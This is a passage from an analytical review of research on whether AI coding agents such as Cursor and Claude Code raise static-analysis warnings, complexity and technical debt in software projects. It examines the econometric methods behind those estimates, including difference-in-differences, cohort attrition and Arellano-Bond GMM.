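|---|---|---|---|
| More code of the same kind | Up | Same | Same |
| Longer functions, same complexity per line | Up | Same | Up |
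| More nesting in the same number of lines | Up | Up | Up |
| A deeply nested function split into short ones | Usually down | Usually down | Down |
| A long file of plain data | Same | Down | Same |

A maintainer who has to deal with every warning needs the total, but comparing the quality of an agent's code with that of other code requires a density or a per-function score. None of these measures adjusts for what the program can do. If an agent takes 200 lines to build a feature that a careful developer would build in 100, the density may not change, but the maintainer has twice as much code to look after. Agents do tend to write verbose code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs and ended up with code 2.3 times as long as programs that humans maintained.

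Software researchers have argued for years about whether to hold code size constant. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) objects to estimating the effect of more coupling (dependence between parts of a program) at a fixed number of lines, because in real programs more coupling usually requires more lines. The argument for holding size constant is that many complexity measures capture little else. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) tested 52 candidate measures on programs that call language models and found that 42 added nothing once the analysis controlled for code size. A study that reports only total warnings or complexity may therefore be measuring how much code was added, not whether the code got worse.

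### Java programs grew, and their structural problems hardly did

Larsen and Moghaddam separately estimated the number of architectural smells, their density and the growth of the code. Architectural smells are problems in how the parts of a program depend on each other, and they detected them with a tool called Arcan. In a cyclic dependency, for example, package A needs package B and B needs A, so developers can't easily change or test either one alone. Arcan also detects components that depend on many others and that many others depend on, packages that rely on less stable packages, and oversized packages. Most of the smells were cycles, which averaged 333 per snapshot, compared with fewer than 10 for each other type.

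The final panel has 1,811 monthly snapshots of 151 repositories, 74 of them adopters. These are the imputation estimates, with 95% intervals converted from logarithms:

| Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Smells per 1,000 lines | −6.7% | −11% to −2% |
| Number of smells | +1.1% | −8% to +11% |
| Lines of code | +12.8% | +4% to +22% |
| Smells per package | −3.1% | −6% to +0.2% |

Smell density fell by 6.7% because the programs grew while the number of smells hardly changed. Larsen and Moghaddam warn that reporting only this drop would encourage headlines claiming that AI improves architecture, even though nothing in the existing structure got better.

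The three main estimates are slightly inconsistent. With 1.1% more smells in 12.8% more code, the density should fall by 10.4%. Most of the discrepancy comes from adding 1 to every density before taking logarithms. At the median density of 3.0 smells per 1,000 lines, a 10.4% fall takes the density to 2.69. Adding 1 turns this into a fall from 4.0 to 3.69, or 7.8%. When Larsen and Moghaddam used only positive densities, without adding 1, they estimated a 13.0% fall.

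Lines of code are also an awkward denominator for this outcome, because a cycle arises from a dependency and a developer can add hundreds of lines inside an existing class without creating a cycle. Packages are a more natural unit, and the fall per package is smaller and not statistically significant. The interval for the number of smells also includes an 11% increase, nearly as much as the code grew. The data therefore contain no evidence that agents damaged the structure of these programs, but they don't rule out modest damage.

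The density was 5.5% lower one month after adoption and 9.5% lower after six months, when the data end. But if structural problems take longer to appear than new lines of code, the density could rise again later.

Missing repositories are a more immediate concern. Larsen and Moghaddam lost 16 adopters and 13 controls from their 90 matched pairs, mostly because Arcan failed on them. The failures were concentrated among the largest programs, where Arcan ran out of memory. Adoption may have caused some of these losses, since an agent that makes a program bigger also makes Arcan more likely to run out of memory.

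To allow for this, Larsen and Moghaddam calculated bounds with a method by the economist David Lee. In its standard form, researchers remove projects from the group that lost a smaller share until the shares match. They do this twice, removing the highest outcomes the first time and the lowest the second. Here that would mean removing about three of the 77 controls. The bounds on the density effect run from −9.9% to −2.3%, and the interval around −2.3% includes zero. Lee's method only corrects for the difference between losing 17.8% of adopters and 14.4% of controls. It can't show what agents did to the large programs missing from both groups.

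### Warnings compared with lines added

Larsen and Moghaddam also infer that code in the Cursor study got worse per line, because warnings rose by 30% and "LOC growth" (growth in lines of code) was only 28.6%. But the 28.6% is the increase in lines added per month, not in the size of the codebases, and it excludes deleted lines.

The burst example shows how misleading this comparison can be. The project has exactly 10 warnings per 1,000 lines throughout, but the burst raises lines added by 38% and warnings by 26%, averaged in logarithms over the six months, so the code would seem to have become cleaner. In a project of 2,000 lines with the same constant warning rate, burst and monthly growth, lines added again rise by 38% but warnings rise by 83%, so the code would seem to have become much worse.

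A separate model by He and colleagues holds the size of the codebase constant, so it is better evidence on warnings per line. Its estimate of Cursor's effect is close to zero, with an approximate 95% interval from −7% to +6%. This is consistent with agents writing more code with about the usual number of warnings per line.

### Complexity beyond size

In the same model, complexity increased by 9.0%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 16%. This is some evidence that the code itself became more complicated.

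Xu and colleagues compared their 11% rise per Python function with an earlier estimate of the total for a whole codebase. The 9.0% figure is the closer comparison, and it agrees well with their 11%.

They still measure different things. The 9.0% is not an accumulated gap, and the per-function score can rise only because functions get longer. For example, if the average function grows from 20 lines with a complexity score of 6 to 22 lines with a score of 6.6, complexity per function rises by 10% but complexity per line stays the same.

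Xu and colleagues' figure for all languages, 3% to 4%, may be smaller because it measures cyclomatic rather than cognitive complexity, so it doesn't necessarily mean that agents do worse in Python. Cyclomatic complexity gives every function one point before counting any conditions. A function with two separate conditions therefore scores 2 for cognitive complexity and 3 for cyclomatic complexity, and a third raises the cognitive score by 50% and the cyclomatic score by 33%. Nesting widens the difference because it adds points only to the cognitive score.

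### Which warnings became more common

He and colleagues also examined what the warnings were about. They collected 195,010 warnings from 933 SonarQube rules in a sample of the adopters' data, and one of the researchers sorted the rules into 20 categories with help from Claude. The table gives the average number of new warnings per repository per month for some of these categories:

| Category | Before adoption | After adoption | Ratio |
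|---|---|---|---|
| Naming conventions | 12.2 | 33.5 | 2.8 |
| Hygiene (unused variables, commented-out code) | 6.6 | 22.7 | 3.5 |
| Complexity | 7.6 | 22.9 | 3.0 |
| Style | 14.5 | 29.3 | 2.0 |
| Logic errors | 7.6 | 9.7 | 1.3 |
| Security | 1.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Outdated functions and interfaces | 17.8 | 13.4 | 0.8 |
| All 20 categories | 132.4 | 244.1 | 1.8 |

The top four categories account for about 60% of the net increase, and security for less than 2%. Most of the new warnings therefore concern code that works but is untidy or hard to read. Security warnings still more than doubled, growing slightly faster than the total. One real vulnerability can harm a project more than a hundred badly named variables can. Logic errors, the category closest to ordinary bugs, rose much less than the total.

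The complexity row also shows that the study's two main quality outcomes overlap. By default, SonarQube issues a warning when a function's cognitive complexity exceeds 15, so some of the increase in warnings counts the increase in complexity a second time.

These figures have no control group, so they include any growth that would have happened without Cursor. They may also undercount warnings from before adoption, because SonarQube may delete resolved warnings from older versions of a project. He and colleagues used only months for which data remained, but that may not remove the problem entirely.

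In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched 1.35 million lines added in agents' and humans' pull requests for patterns that suggest security problems, such as passwords written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'. Kraishan also concludes that the density per line is similar, but this comparison hardly adjusts for size, because it ranks pull requests by density and more than 90% of them tie at zero however long they are.

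Claude Code had the highest share of pull requests with a suspicious pattern, 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans. Longer changes have more places for a problem, so the higher share does not establish that Claude Code's code was less secure per line. Kraishan also names size as the confounder to watch.

### How many warnings point to real problems?

*Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes* (2019) reports that SonarQube's makers have said they expect no false positives from its reliability and maintainability rules. But when Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues (2021) checked 384 SonarQube warnings by hand for *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools*, they judged only 69, or 18%, to be correct. They used an old version of SonarQube on Java programs from a 2013 collection, so the figure may not apply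 to the Cursor study, which used a newer version on mostly TypeScript and Python projects.

If 18% of warnings are real in every project and every month, false positives don't distort a percentage effect, because real problems rise by the same percentage as warnings. The two percentages can differ if the agent's additional warnings are more or less likely to be real than the old ones. Suppose a project would have had 100 warnings, 18 of them real, and an agent brings the total to 130. The number of real problems hasn't changed if all 30 extra warnings are false, but it has risen from 18 to 48, an increase of 167%, if they are all real.

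Naming warnings are especially doubtful because projects have their own conventions. Lenarduzzi and colleagues found that another tool, PMD, flagged certain classes for not having "Abstract" in their names, even where this contradicted a project's guidelines. A correct warning can also be trivial. Checkstyle had the highest precision of the six tools, 86%, largely because it reports simple matters such as indentation.

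Developers could review a few hundred warnings sampled from adopters and controls, before and after adoption, and judge whether each was a real problem without knowing which group it came from. That would show whether real problems rose by more or less than 30%.

### Scores built for human readers

Cognitive complexity has better support as a measure of how long people take to understand code. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) combined ten studies in which people read 427 pieces of code. The score had a correlation of 0.54 with the time people took, −0.29 with their ratings of how easy the code was to understand, and only −0.13 with how often they answered correctly. People may compensate for difficult code by reading it more slowly.

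A correlation of 0.54 means the score accounts for about 29% of the variation in reading time. Some of that may reflect length, since longer pieces of code usually have higher scores and take longer to read. Almost all the code had low scores, and only two of the ten studies included any pieces that scored above 15. The results are therefore weak evidence about the very complicated functions that worry maintainers most.

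A developer fixing a bug reads a few functions rather than the whole project, so a 41.6% rise in a codebase's total complexity does not imply that each change takes 41.6% longer. If the rise came entirely from new, ordinary functions, a developer working on the old ones might notice no difference.

### When agents maintain the code

Agents now read code too, and complexity may hinder them less than it hinders people. Trivedi and Schmitt, who work for SonarSource, tested this with six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one had between 3.6 and 53 times as many SonarQube warnings as the other. Claude Code attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 trials in total.

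The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made almost no difference to whether it completed the work. On the cleaner code, it used 7.1% fewer input tokens (units of text the model reads) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Token use varied widely by task, from 47% fewer input tokens on the cleaner version to 44% more. SonarSource sells tools for cleaning code, and its researchers chose the repositories and tasks, but the nearly equal pass rates do little to help its business.

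The contrast in that experiment was far larger than any in the Cursor study. If removing most of a project's warnings cuts an agent's reading by about 7%, a 30% rise in warnings would probably add very little. The result for complexity is weaker still. On the 13 tasks that involved especially complicated code, the agent used 1.8% more input tokens on the cleaner version, because the clean-up had spread the same logic over more functions.

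Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, found a somewhat larger difference in token use during code review. They used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 made by CodeScene, the company where Borg works. They had agents review and fix 465 pull requests that other agents had written. Each additional point of CodeHealth went with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. The relationship disappeared when they adjusted for file size. They interpret this to mean that unhealthy code takes more tokens because its files are larger. It could also mean that token use depends on file length and the rest of the score adds little.

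Less capable models seem to depend more on clean code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) asked models to refactor programs without changing their behavior. All five medium-sized models broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. Claude Sonnet's refactored code passed the tests for 86.8% of the healthy programs and 84.0% of the unhealthy ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sonnet was tested on only a fifth as many programs as the other models, and the interval includes an advantage for healthy code of up to 7 percentage points.

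Researchers also disagree about whether classical complexity scores measure how hard code is for models. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026), DeepSeek-Coder-V2 correctly predicted what simple functions would do 93.5% of the time, compared with 52.8% for complex ones. *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent correlation between the classical scores and models' performance. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the models in current agents, so its results may not apply to them.

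The same code can therefore be easier or harder to maintain depending on who maintains it. In a project where people review and repair the code, an increase of around 10% in complexity per function probably slows their reading somewhat. Where agents do most of that work, failing tests may be a better warning sign than a high complexity score, since broken behaviour was what made later tasks harder for agents in the experiment by Pan and colleagues.

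## Can a window of a few months show a long-run cost?

Technical debt can slow a project for years, but the event-study plots in these studies stop six months after adoption. That is long enough to show whether warnings stay high after the first burst of new code, but not whether they keep rising in the second year or whether other problems appear only then.

### Persistence, growth and delay

A cost can persist, keep growing or appear only after a delay. The table gives invented paths for an agent's effect on warnings, in per cent:

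| Months after adoption | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Lasts six months, then fades | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Keeps growing | 10 | 25 | 40 | 70 | 130 |
| Grows, then levels off | 10 | 25 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Appears only later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

In a plot that ends at month 6, the first two rows look identical, as do the next two, and the last row looks like no effect.

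How the effect changes over time also depends on whether it is measured as a percentage or a count. If a project would have gone from 200 warnings to 260 without the agent, a constant 30% gap means 60 extra warnings at first and 78 later. The extra warnings left by a single burst of code shrink as a percentage as the project grows.

In the Cursor plots, warnings stay above their predicted level, at least with the imputation estimator. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Cursor study, calls this a "sustained accumulation" of warnings. But a persistent gap shows accumulation only if it is larger in later months than in earlier ones.

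Agarwal and colleagues found a pattern closer to a growing effect. Where the agent was a project's first AI tool, complexity was 20.7% above its predicted level in the adoption month and about 49% above it by month 5. The effect on warnings was also larger than average in months 4 and 5, at 22% to 31%. The data fit both a continued rise in log complexity at the same rate, which would put complexity about 230% above its predicted level after two years, and a levelling off at month 5, which would keep it about 49% above.

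Larsen and Moghaddam's estimated effect on smell density was still growing at month 6. They advise treating six-month results as preliminary and checking again after at least 12 months.

None of these plots shows a delayed cost, since the effects on warnings and complexity begin at or soon after adoption. A cost that begins in month 9 would not appear in any of them, because none extends that far.

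### Fewer and different projects in later months

Extending the Cursor plots to a year would not help much with the existing data, which end in August 2025. Most adopters had started only a few months earlier:

| Months after adoption | Latest adoption month with data | Adopters, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2025 | 806 |
| 6 | February 2025 | 544 |
| 8 | December 2024 | 252 |
| 10 | October 2024 | about 170 |
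| 12 | August 2024 | 48 |

Every project with ten months of follow-up adopted Cursor before Cursor had an agent mode. A ten-month estimate would therefore differ from a five-month estimate in both the projects it covers and the version of Cursor they started with.

A changing mix can make constant effects seem to grow, as in the earlier event-study example, and can even make falling effects seem to rise. Suppose 100 early adopters have seven months of data and 300 late adopters have four. The early adopters used a cruder version of the tool, which added more warnings. In both cohorts the number of extra warnings falls every month:

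| Months after adoption | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cohort (100 projects) | 60 | 58 | 56 | 54 | 52 | 50 | 48 |
| Late cohort (300 projects) | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | – | – | – |
| Average in the plot | 30 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 52 | 50 | 48 |

The average more than doubles at month 4 because the late cohort drops out. Callaway and Sant'Anna give a similar example with three cohorts, in which every cohort's effect declines but the plotted effect rises. A researcher could keep the same cohorts at every point by plotting both cohorts for months 0 to 3, or only the early cohort for months 0 to 6. Either plot would correctly slope downwards, but the longer one would use only a quarter of the projects.

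A changing mix of projects could explain some of the rise in complexity in Agarwal and colleagues' results. Their data end in November 2025, so projects that adopted in July have no month 5, and those that adopted in June have no month 6. But the mix probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If half the projects had dropped out by month 5 and every project's effect was constant over time, the effect in the projects that dropped out would have to be about −2% for the average to go from 20.7% to 49%.

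The change in cohorts also makes the pre-trend test weaker support for long-run estimates. *Cohort-Anchored HonestDiD* (Liu, 2025) re-examines data on American minimum wages and teenage employment, with cohorts of 100, 223 and 584 counties. The largest cohort supplies 64% to 100% of the weight in the years before treatment, then drops out after its first treated year. The estimates for the third and fourth years come entirely from the cohort of 100. A flat pre-trend would therefore mainly be evidence about counties that contribute nothing to the long-run estimates.

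The comparison group for the 100 counties also shrinks, from 2,184 controls to 1,377, as other counties raise their minimum wages. When cohorts diverge differently, Liu recommends comparing each cohort with its own earlier trend, although this usually gives wider intervals. More than two-thirds of the adopters in the Cursor study started in early 2025, so its pre-trend test is also weaker evidence about the 2024 adopters, who would supply the longest follow-up.

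### Projects that drop out

Rows are also missing within cohorts. The 461 Cursor adopters from February and March 2025 could each have at least six months of data from adoption onwards, but they average 4.8, so at least 20% of their possible rows are missing. The 166 that adopted by October 2024 could each have at least 11 months, but they average 7.6, so at least 31% are missing. Owners may have deleted repositories or made them private, or SonarQube may have failed on them.

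The effect of these gaps depends on which projects leave. Suppose an agent adds 10% more warnings in half the projects and 60% more in the other half, for an average of 35%. If the badly affected projects shut down after three months, the average falls to 10%, and the agent's effect seems to fade. If the mildly affected projects become inactive instead, the average rises to 60%, and the effect seems to grow.

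The first case is more worrying for a study of technical debt, since developers might abandon a project whose code has become unmanageable. Larsen and Moghaddam note that their sample excludes projects abandoned before they collected their data, which could make agents look less harmful than they are.

Later estimates also have to absorb more of any difference in trend between adopters and controls, because that difference adds up every month.

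### Does debt slow later work?

The Cursor study's second model looks for the interest on technical debt more directly. It estimates whether a project with more complexity or more warnings this month adds fewer lines next month. In simplified form, with lines added (L) and complexity (C) in logarithms:

Lᵢₜ = ρLᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γCᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + βDᵢₜ + μᵢ + λₜ + other controls + εᵢₜ

ρ measures how much of last month's output carries over, γ is the effect of last month's complexity, and β is the effect of having adopted Cursor. μᵢ is a constant for each repository, and λₜ is a constant for each month. Economists call this a dynamic panel model because past values of the outcome help predict its present value. A second version replaces complexity with warnings.

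The first step is to subtract each month's equation from the next month's. This removes μᵢ, the term for permanent differences between projects, and leaves an equation relating month-to-month changes.

An ordinary regression on those changes would still be misleading. Suppose a project normally adds 1,000 lines a month but adds 5,000 in March to finish a feature. Its complexity rises from 500 to 700 in March, and in April it adds 1,000 lines again. Output fell after complexity rose, but only because it returned to normal. The regression would count that drop as evidence that complexity slows work.

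The method that He and colleagues use, developed by Manuel Arellano and Stephen Bond in 1991, gets around this with instruments. An instrument is a variable that helps to predict the change in complexity but has no other connection to the change in output. He and colleagues use values from two and three months earlier, before the busy month in the example. With a single instrument and no other variables, the estimate would be

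γ̂ = cov(old complexity, later change in lines added) / cov(old complexity, later change in complexity),

where cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities move together. With several instruments, the generalised method of moments (GMM) chooses the coefficients that bring the instruments as close as possible to being uncorrelated with the errors.

The estimates are large and precise:

| | Complexity | Warnings |
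|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on the next month's lines added (standard error) | −0.718 (0.098) | −0.588 (0.092) |
| Fall in lines added after a doubling | 39% | 33% |
| Fall given in the preprint's text | 64.5% | 50.3% |
| Fall implied by the main estimates (+41.6% and +30.3%) | 22% | 14% |

The second and third rows should agree. Both variables are in logarithms, so doubling complexity multiplies lines added by 2^−0.718 = 0.608, a fall of 39%. Doubling warnings multiplies lines added by 2^−0.588 = 0.665, a fall of 33%. The preprint gets its figures by dropping the minus signs, which gives 2^0.718 = 1.645 and 2^0.588 = 1.503, or increases of 64.5% and 50.3%.

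This error doesn't affect the calculation that led He and colleagues to doubt that debt alone explains the lost speed. In the complexity model, β is 1.044, so adoption multiplies lines added by e^1.044 = 2.84. Cancelling that would take an increase in complexity to

e^(1.044/0.718) = 4.3 times

its starting level. Warnings would have to reach 5.9 times theirs. The preprint's abstract is less cautious and calls debt a major factor in the long-term slowdown.

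The more cautious view fits the timing better. The gain in lines added fell from 281.3% in the first month to 48.4% in the second. Complexity would have had to rise almost fourfold within that month to cause such a fall, based on the model's coefficient.

Debt could still reduce output, though by less and more gradually. The β of 1.044 probably overstates Cursor's continuing benefit. The model uses month-to-month changes, and D changes only in the month of adoption, so β comes mainly from the first burst of output. If the continuing benefit were only 28%, the measured 41.6% rise in complexity would be enough to cancel it.

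However, the debt coefficients hold codebase size constant, while much of the extra debt after adopting Cursor came with extra code. The complexity model also has a coefficient of +0.869 on lines of code, so if size and complexity both doubled, lines added would rise by about 11%. Part of the positive link between codebase size and lines added may be automatic, because adding lines makes the codebase larger. Even so, the falls of 22% and 14% in the table probably overstate the slowdown, because they are calculated as if the codebase had not grown.

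### What the instruments require

The causal claim depends on the older values being valid instruments. They must predict the later changes in complexity, which *Optimal Estimation Methodologies for Panel Data Regression Models* (2023) calls relevance, and they must be unrelated to anything else that changes output, which it calls exogeneity.

Relevance is doubtful because a codebase's total complexity changes slowly. If a project's complexity was 10,000 in January, it will probably be near 10,000 in March, but the January figure does little to predict whether it will rise or fall by 200 in April. The denominator of the formula is then close to zero, so small errors can change the estimate a lot. *The Africa-Dummy* (2019), a study of economic growth, describes the same problem with national income per person, which also changes slowly.

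Weak instruments tend to pull the estimate towards the one an ordinary regression would give. In the busy-month example that estimate is too negative, so weak instruments could make debt look more harmful than it is. Researchers can add restrictions to get stronger instruments, but *Back to Feedback* (2025) warns that too many create another bias.

Exogeneity would fail if, for example, projects worked in cycles. A team might build features until February, when complexity is high, and then spend April fixing bugs and adding few lines. February's complexity would predict April's low output even if complexity had no effect on how fast anyone worked. High complexity would also predict low output if a team noticed its code getting messy and stopped adding features for a while. The drop in output would then be a consequence of debt, but it wouldn't mean that each change took longer.

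He et al. ran the standard checks on their two debt models. The Sargan test, which checks whether the instruments conflict, gave p-values of 0.633 and 0.639, and a test for errors that persist over two months gave 0.393 and 0.330. None of these values is a warning sign, and He et al. call the results "a solid ground for causal interpretation".

That goes too far, because instruments that all share the same flaw can agree with one another. Passing the test can also depend on how many instruments a researcher uses. *Efficient GMM and Weighting Matrix under Misspecification* (2026) reanalyzes the data on 140 British firms that Arellano and Bond used to introduce the method. The full set of instruments passes a validity test (p = 0.220), but a smaller set fails it (p = 0.040). He et al. use only two lags, which limits this sensitivity to the number of instruments. Their results are reasonable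 evidence that output tends to fall after debt rises, but weaker evidence that the debt causes the fall.

### Developers who stop using the tool

The main rival explanation for the lost speed is that developers stopped using Cursor. He and colleagues find this highly plausible but can't test it, because configuration files don't show whether anyone still uses the tool.

If developers simply stop using the tool, output should return to its predicted level, whereas if debt slows them down, output should fall below that level once the tool's boost has gone. In the Cursor study, output returned to roughly the predicted level. This fits abandonment better, but the result would look the same if the tool still boosted output and debt cancelled the gain.

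Agarwal and colleagues estimate that by month 6, projects that had used an AI editor before adopting an agent added about 61% fewer lines and made 35% fewer commits than predicted. Debt is a possible cause, but complexity in this group was at most 62% above its predicted level, which would reduce lines added by only 29% according to the Cursor model's coefficient. The group also has just 117 adopters and 73 controls, and many of the adopters have no data for month 6.

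Abandonment affects the quality estimates too. Suppose each month of use adds 10 warnings that nobody fixes. A project that uses the agent throughout months 0 to 6 ends with 70 extra warnings, while one that stops after month 0 ends with 10. If half the projects stop after month 0, the average is 40 rather than 70. If they all stop then, the curve stays flat at 10, which looks as if continued use adds no more warnings.

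*Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) explains that when units can leave treatment, the effect at a late date mixes different lengths of treatment and different amounts of time since it ended. An estimate for month 6 therefore measures the effect of having tried Cursor six months earlier, which can be quite different from the effect of using it for six months.

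Companies may see a different pattern. Open-source volunteers can drop a tool whenever they like, but an employer may have paid for it and may expect people to keep using it. He et al. suggest that companies might also catch more problems through compulsory reviews and tests. Longer use could increase the harm to code quality and stricter checks could reduce it, but the open-source results don't show which effect would be larger.

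### Old tools and long follow-ups

A study with a long follow-up can only measure projects that adopted an older version of the tool. In December 2026, a project can have two years of data after adoption only if it adopted Cursor by December 2024, before agent mode became the default. If its developers kept using Cursor, they received new versions and models during those two years, so the two-year effect would reflect a mix of versions.

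This makes it hard to separate the effect of longer use from the effect of newer tools, because

months of use = current month − adoption month.

Suppose the extra complexity grows by 2 percentage points with each month of use. We would see the same numbers if length of use had no effect, but each monthly release of the tool added 2 points in every project and each monthly cohort started 2 points lower than the one before. Comparing cohorts in the same calendar month separates the two explanations only if early and late adopters would otherwise respond alike.

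The software around the model also changes. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) calls this software the agent harness, the layer that governs how an agent behaves. An agent that runs a project's tests and static analyser before it submits a change could leave fewer warnings than Cursor did in 2024, even with the same model.

He and colleagues describe their study as a snapshot of 2024 and 2025 and think future tools will probably be able to address the quality problems. They also say that later adopters might see stronger effects because the tools are improving. Both could happen, since a better agent may leave fewer problems per line but write much more code. If an agent doubles the amount of code in a project, and the added code has 30% fewer warnings per line than the rest, the project ends up with 70% more warnings than it would have had without the agent.

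The percentages from 2024 and 2025 are therefore poor forecasts for later agents. The link between more code and more warnings is likely to last longer, because it doesn't depend on a particular model. How much those warnings matter in the long run will depend partly on whether newer agents can clean up code that older ones wrote.

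## What do studies with other designs add?

Usage logs can show when a developer first used an agent, company records can show whether people kept using it, and experimenters can choose when developers start. The repository studies had none of these advantages. Researchers with better data on adoption, though, have mostly measured output. Their results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely but are weak evidence about costs that build up slowly.

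### Usage records, with controls from a year earlier

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and followed adopters from 11 weeks before they started using an AI tool to 30 weeks after. The researchers took adoption dates for GitHub Copilot's autocomplete and its in-editor agent from internal Microsoft records. For Claude Code and Codex, they had only public traces, which have the errors described earlier.

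The control group is the bigger improvement. Each adopter's control is a developer with similar recent activity in the same calendar week one year earlier. Someone who adopted Claude Code in June 2025 therefore has a control from June 2024, before Claude Code existed, so the control can't have been using it undetected. The drawback is that the comparison attributes the effects of anything else that changed between the two years to the agent. If commits would have risen by 8% after June 2025 without the agent, but rose by only 3% after June 2024, the method would count the extra 5 percentage points as the agent's effect. The researchers tested for this bias by applying the method to two tools without AI, and found very small effects.

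Agents that edit files while the developer watches raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases (published versions of a program) by 20%. Autocomplete, these agents and agents that work alone together raised commits by 180% and releases by about 30%. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the 30% figure includes no separate effect for agents that work alone, because they can't release software themselves.

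Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. Their model treats each stage of development as a combination of what the previous stage produced and the effort people add. If a tool multiplies the code entering a stage by A and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much the stage's output depends on incoming code, and σ measures how easily more code can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ were 0.5, doubling the code would raise the stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

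Other factors could explain some of the drop. Agents tend to write verbose code, so more lines need not mean more features. The analysis of commits includes 17,346 Claude Code adopters, but the release estimates cover only the 2,800 of them who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. The effects on commits were smaller for more active developers, so the two estimates may differ partly because they describe different people.

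The study uses ratings and downloads in four app marketplaces in place of a direct measure of code quality. Total use of new apps did not rise, even though the number of new apps generally did. Poor apps could explain this, but so could users taking time to discover good ones. The gap between lines and releases is more relevant to technical debt, because it suggests that each release now brings more code to maintain. It is unclear how much more, because the estimates average each developer's percentage change, and a few hundred extra lines from someone who had written almost nothing can count as an enormous increase.

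Editor logs have a similar limitation. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), AI users typed 587 more characters each month than the month before, compared with 75 for non-users. These figures don't show whether the code got better or worse.

### A company that ordered twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company's logs recorded who used Cursor or Claude Code each month, so the researchers could see whether developers kept using the tools, which configuration files don't show.

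Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The effect of individual adoption is smaller and depends on the estimator:

| Estimator | Average effect of adoption on pull requests |
|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects | +22% |
| Cohort-by-month | +18% (not significant) |
| Imputation | +14% (p < 0.10) |

The researchers prefer a figure of 46%, which includes the gain associated with accumulated use by April 2026. They suspect that the two newer methods understate the effect, because those methods treat the company-wide rise in early 2026 as a time effect rather than an effect of AI use. But the higher figure comes from a regression that uses earlier adopters as controls, and productive developers also accumulate more AI use.

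The imputation and cohort-by-month estimates are close to each other in the company study, whose models have no changing covariates such as lines of code. This is a little more evidence that covariates or missing months caused the conflict in the Cursor data.

Even company logs miss some AI use. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored, and 87 of the 451 adopters had submitted one before their first logged month. Correcting for both raised the baseline regression estimate from 42% to 51%.

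The evidence on quality comes mainly from reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly across the company. Developers mostly revert changes that visibly break something soon after the merge. Once other code depends on a change, undoing it becomes impractical, so they write a fix instead. They also rarely revert a working function because it duplicates another or is hard to read, so a team could accumulate technical debt for years without its revert rate changing.

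Growth in the number of pull requests also makes the revert rate look better. Suppose developers revert 2% of pull requests one month after merging them. If they merge 1,000 pull requests in one month and 1,100 in the next, the 20 reverts in the second month are only 1.8% of that month's total, although the code is just as likely to fail.

Problems also have to be noticed before a change can be reverted, and people were checking less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The study also reports that developers' own revert rates did not rise when they adopted AI, but this measure counts the reverts each developer submits. If a colleague reverts a developer's work, it counts toward the colleague's total.

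The increase in bug fixes is more worrying. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the model implies 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. That would raise the share of bug fixes from the early-2025 average of about 14% to 20%. The data don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. The researchers also identified fixes from pull request titles, which AI tools write differently from people.

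The researchers also checked what happened after each merge. Developers who submitted AI-labelled pull requests were more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also more likely to submit a new feature. When the researchers adjusted for how busy developers were, the difference was 0.3 percentage points (p = 0.78). The longest window was 14 days, far too short to detect most technical debt.

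The company study therefore gives good evidence against a large immediate increase in failures. It does not measure warnings or complexity, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out quality costs.

### Trends before and after, without controls

As projects without agents become scarce, researchers could stop using them as controls and compare each project with its own past. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 608 open-source repositories in *From Conversation to Contribution*. They dated adoption by the first saved conversation with an AI coding assistant and found no broad decline in their measures of quality.

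Their method is an interrupted time series. For each outcome Y in repository i and month m, they estimated

log(1 + Yᵢₘ) = αᵢ + β₁PreTimeᵢₘ + β₂Postᵢₘ + β₃PostTimeᵢₘ + β₄log(1 + Ageᵢₘ) + εᵢₘ

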